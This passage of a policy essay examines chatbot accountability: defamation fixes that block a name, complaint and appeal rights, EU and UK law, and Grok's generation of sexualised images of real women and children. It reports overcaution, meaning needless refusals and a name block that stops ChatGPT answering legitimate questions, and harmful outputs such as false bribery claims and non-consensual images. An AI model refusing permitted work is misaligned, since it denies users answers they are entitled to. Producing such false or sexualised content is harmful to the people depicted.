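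Fixing a chatbot's false statement can also block legitimate answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as having been imprisoned for bribery. Blocking his name stopped the false claim, but it also kept ChatGPT from answering questions about his work as mayor or about other men with the same name. A better remedy would be to make the chatbot consult reliable sources about him, then test it with many differently worded questions.

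| Complaint | Who should be able to make it | What a successful complaint should change |
|---|---|---|
| A needless refusal | The user | The answer, if it is still useful, and the rule or training behind it |
| A closed account | The account holder | Access to the account and its saved conversations |
| A false claim about a person | That person, with or without an account | What the chatbot tells everyone about them |
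| A sexual image of a real person | The person in the image | Copies on the company's services, and the generator's ability to make more |
| Unequal treatment of a language or political view | Users, researchers and campaign groups | The model, followed by a published retest |

Companies should not show a defamed person other people's private chats, but they could let anyone check for free what the chatbot says about them and report errors without opening an account.

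### What developers offer now

Carozza and Nossel want chatbot users to be able to object to false or harmful content, receive a reply, and reach a person when the harm is severe. Developers have done more to publish their rules than to meet these demands. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents setting out their rules, and xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, but Meta kept its detailed standards private.

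Someone who loses a ChatGPT or Claude account can appeal. Anthropic publishes the number of account bans, appeals and successful appeals. But a user who clicks the thumbs-down button under an answer normally gets no reply. Developers often report how many test prompts a new model refuses, but no leading developer appears to publish regular figures on how often its models refuse real users in each language.

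Appel recommends that governments and companies take four lessons from social media. The first is to counter bias, and the suspicion of it, through transparency, oversight boards, researcher access and public input. The others are to address specific concerns such as election integrity while investing in safety staff, to support social science that uses large datasets, and to give more attention to the world outside the West.

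Researcher access is probably the most urgent of these, because a chatbot's omissions leave no public trace. Reading users' private conversations would be a serious intrusion, so companies could instead publish totals, share conversations that users have agreed to donate, and let researchers test their models at scale. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend accounts for good-faith safety testing. An oversight board for chatbots should also work differently from Meta's, because a ruling on one answer would resolve little when the chatbot may word the next one differently. The board would do better to test thousands of answers, as the Oversight Board did with its protest flyers.

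### How EU and UK law reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such designation of an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

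Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the duties that will now apply to ChatGPT's search function: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission will have to decide how far these duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web.

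The list does not include giving reasons or hearing appeals. Those duties apply to services that store or publish users' content, and they protect people whose content a company restricts. When ChatGPT refuses to explain a slogan, it hasn't removed anything the user posted. The designation should reveal more about OpenAI's risks and safeguards, but the woman in Dublin still won't have a right to appeal a refusal.

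British law left larger gaps. The Online Safety Act covers services that publish pornography, search more than one website or database, or let users share content with one another. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act. A companion app that encouraged a user to harm himself could therefore be exempt because it did not search the web or let users share content.

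Parliament has begun to close the gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, includes powers to impose various Online Safety Act duties concerning illegal content, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Ministers still needed to use secondary legislation, or detailed rules made under an existing Act (Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*). In October, the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) still described the Online Safety Act as applying to user-to-user and search services, with no separate category for chatbots.

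### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports estimates that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had also made about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

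Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had measures in place to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The Commission was not convinced and opened its own investigation on 26 January.

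The public outcry and the threat of enforcement apparently changed the product within days, but the formal process has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no findings on the images. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content. While gathering evidence, it had also found that some accounts could get past X's age checks for pornography, and X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

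X's risk assessments should have prevented the episode but did not. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The European Commission is examining, among other things, whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

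The case also shows that outside oversight depends on where an image appears. Ofcom could investigate X because users shared Grok's pictures there. But Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act generally covers images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another. Even for pornographic images, the relevant duty is to check users' ages, which does not protect the woman in the picture. Outsiders could estimate the number of images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but they had no such way to count those made in private.

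Regulators can avoid part of this problem by testing a product themselves. In February and March 2026, Ofcom planned to examine X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests also work for private chatbots and don't require anyone to read users' conversations.

People in the images have gained some protection. In the EU, they can complain to a national regulator, as IT-Online notes, whereas Ofcom can't resolve individual complaints. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent. The Crime and Policing Act introduces a duty to take such images down within 48 hours, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. At its January rate, Grok would have made another 400,000 images in that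 time, so a takedown duty is a poor substitute for fixing the generator. The same Act creates new offences aimed at the generators, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026.

### Paperwork and political pressure

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed that ban or could have enforced the rules it already had. Disclosure duties raise a similar doubt, because a company may learn to write better reports without making its product safer. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk from scam adverts had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding, but if it is correct, the reports did little to protect people from losing money to scams.

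The reports were still somewhat useful, because the Commission could compare what Meta wrote with what it did. X's failure to mention Grok is now evidence against X in the same way. Regulators could make the duty harder to satisfy with paperwork alone by asking for test results. For example, the maker of an image generator could report how many of 1,000 attempts to undress a person in a photograph succeeded, and an auditor could repeat the test. A company with two or three people on its safety team, as Grok reportedly had for most of 2025, would then find it difficult to conceal weak safeguards with a well-written report.

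A more serious objection is that disclosure gives governments influence over lawful speech. The DSA's list of risks includes effects on elections and public debate, and a company may suppress lawful opinions to please a regulator. In 2024, a US appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. British critics of the Online Safety Act also worry about free expression. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that the Act is already too prescriptive and that adding chatbots would complicate it.

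Even without disclosure duties, officials can put pressure on companies in private. They can also push for less enforcement as well as more. According to Vergnolle, the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less. The law can reduce the danger of government pressure by requiring companies to publish error rates, give reasons and give independent researchers access, without telling them which lawful opinions to allow. It should also require regulators to publish what they ask companies to change. This matters more for chatbots than for platforms, because users won't be notified when a company changes its chatbot's answers at an official's private request.
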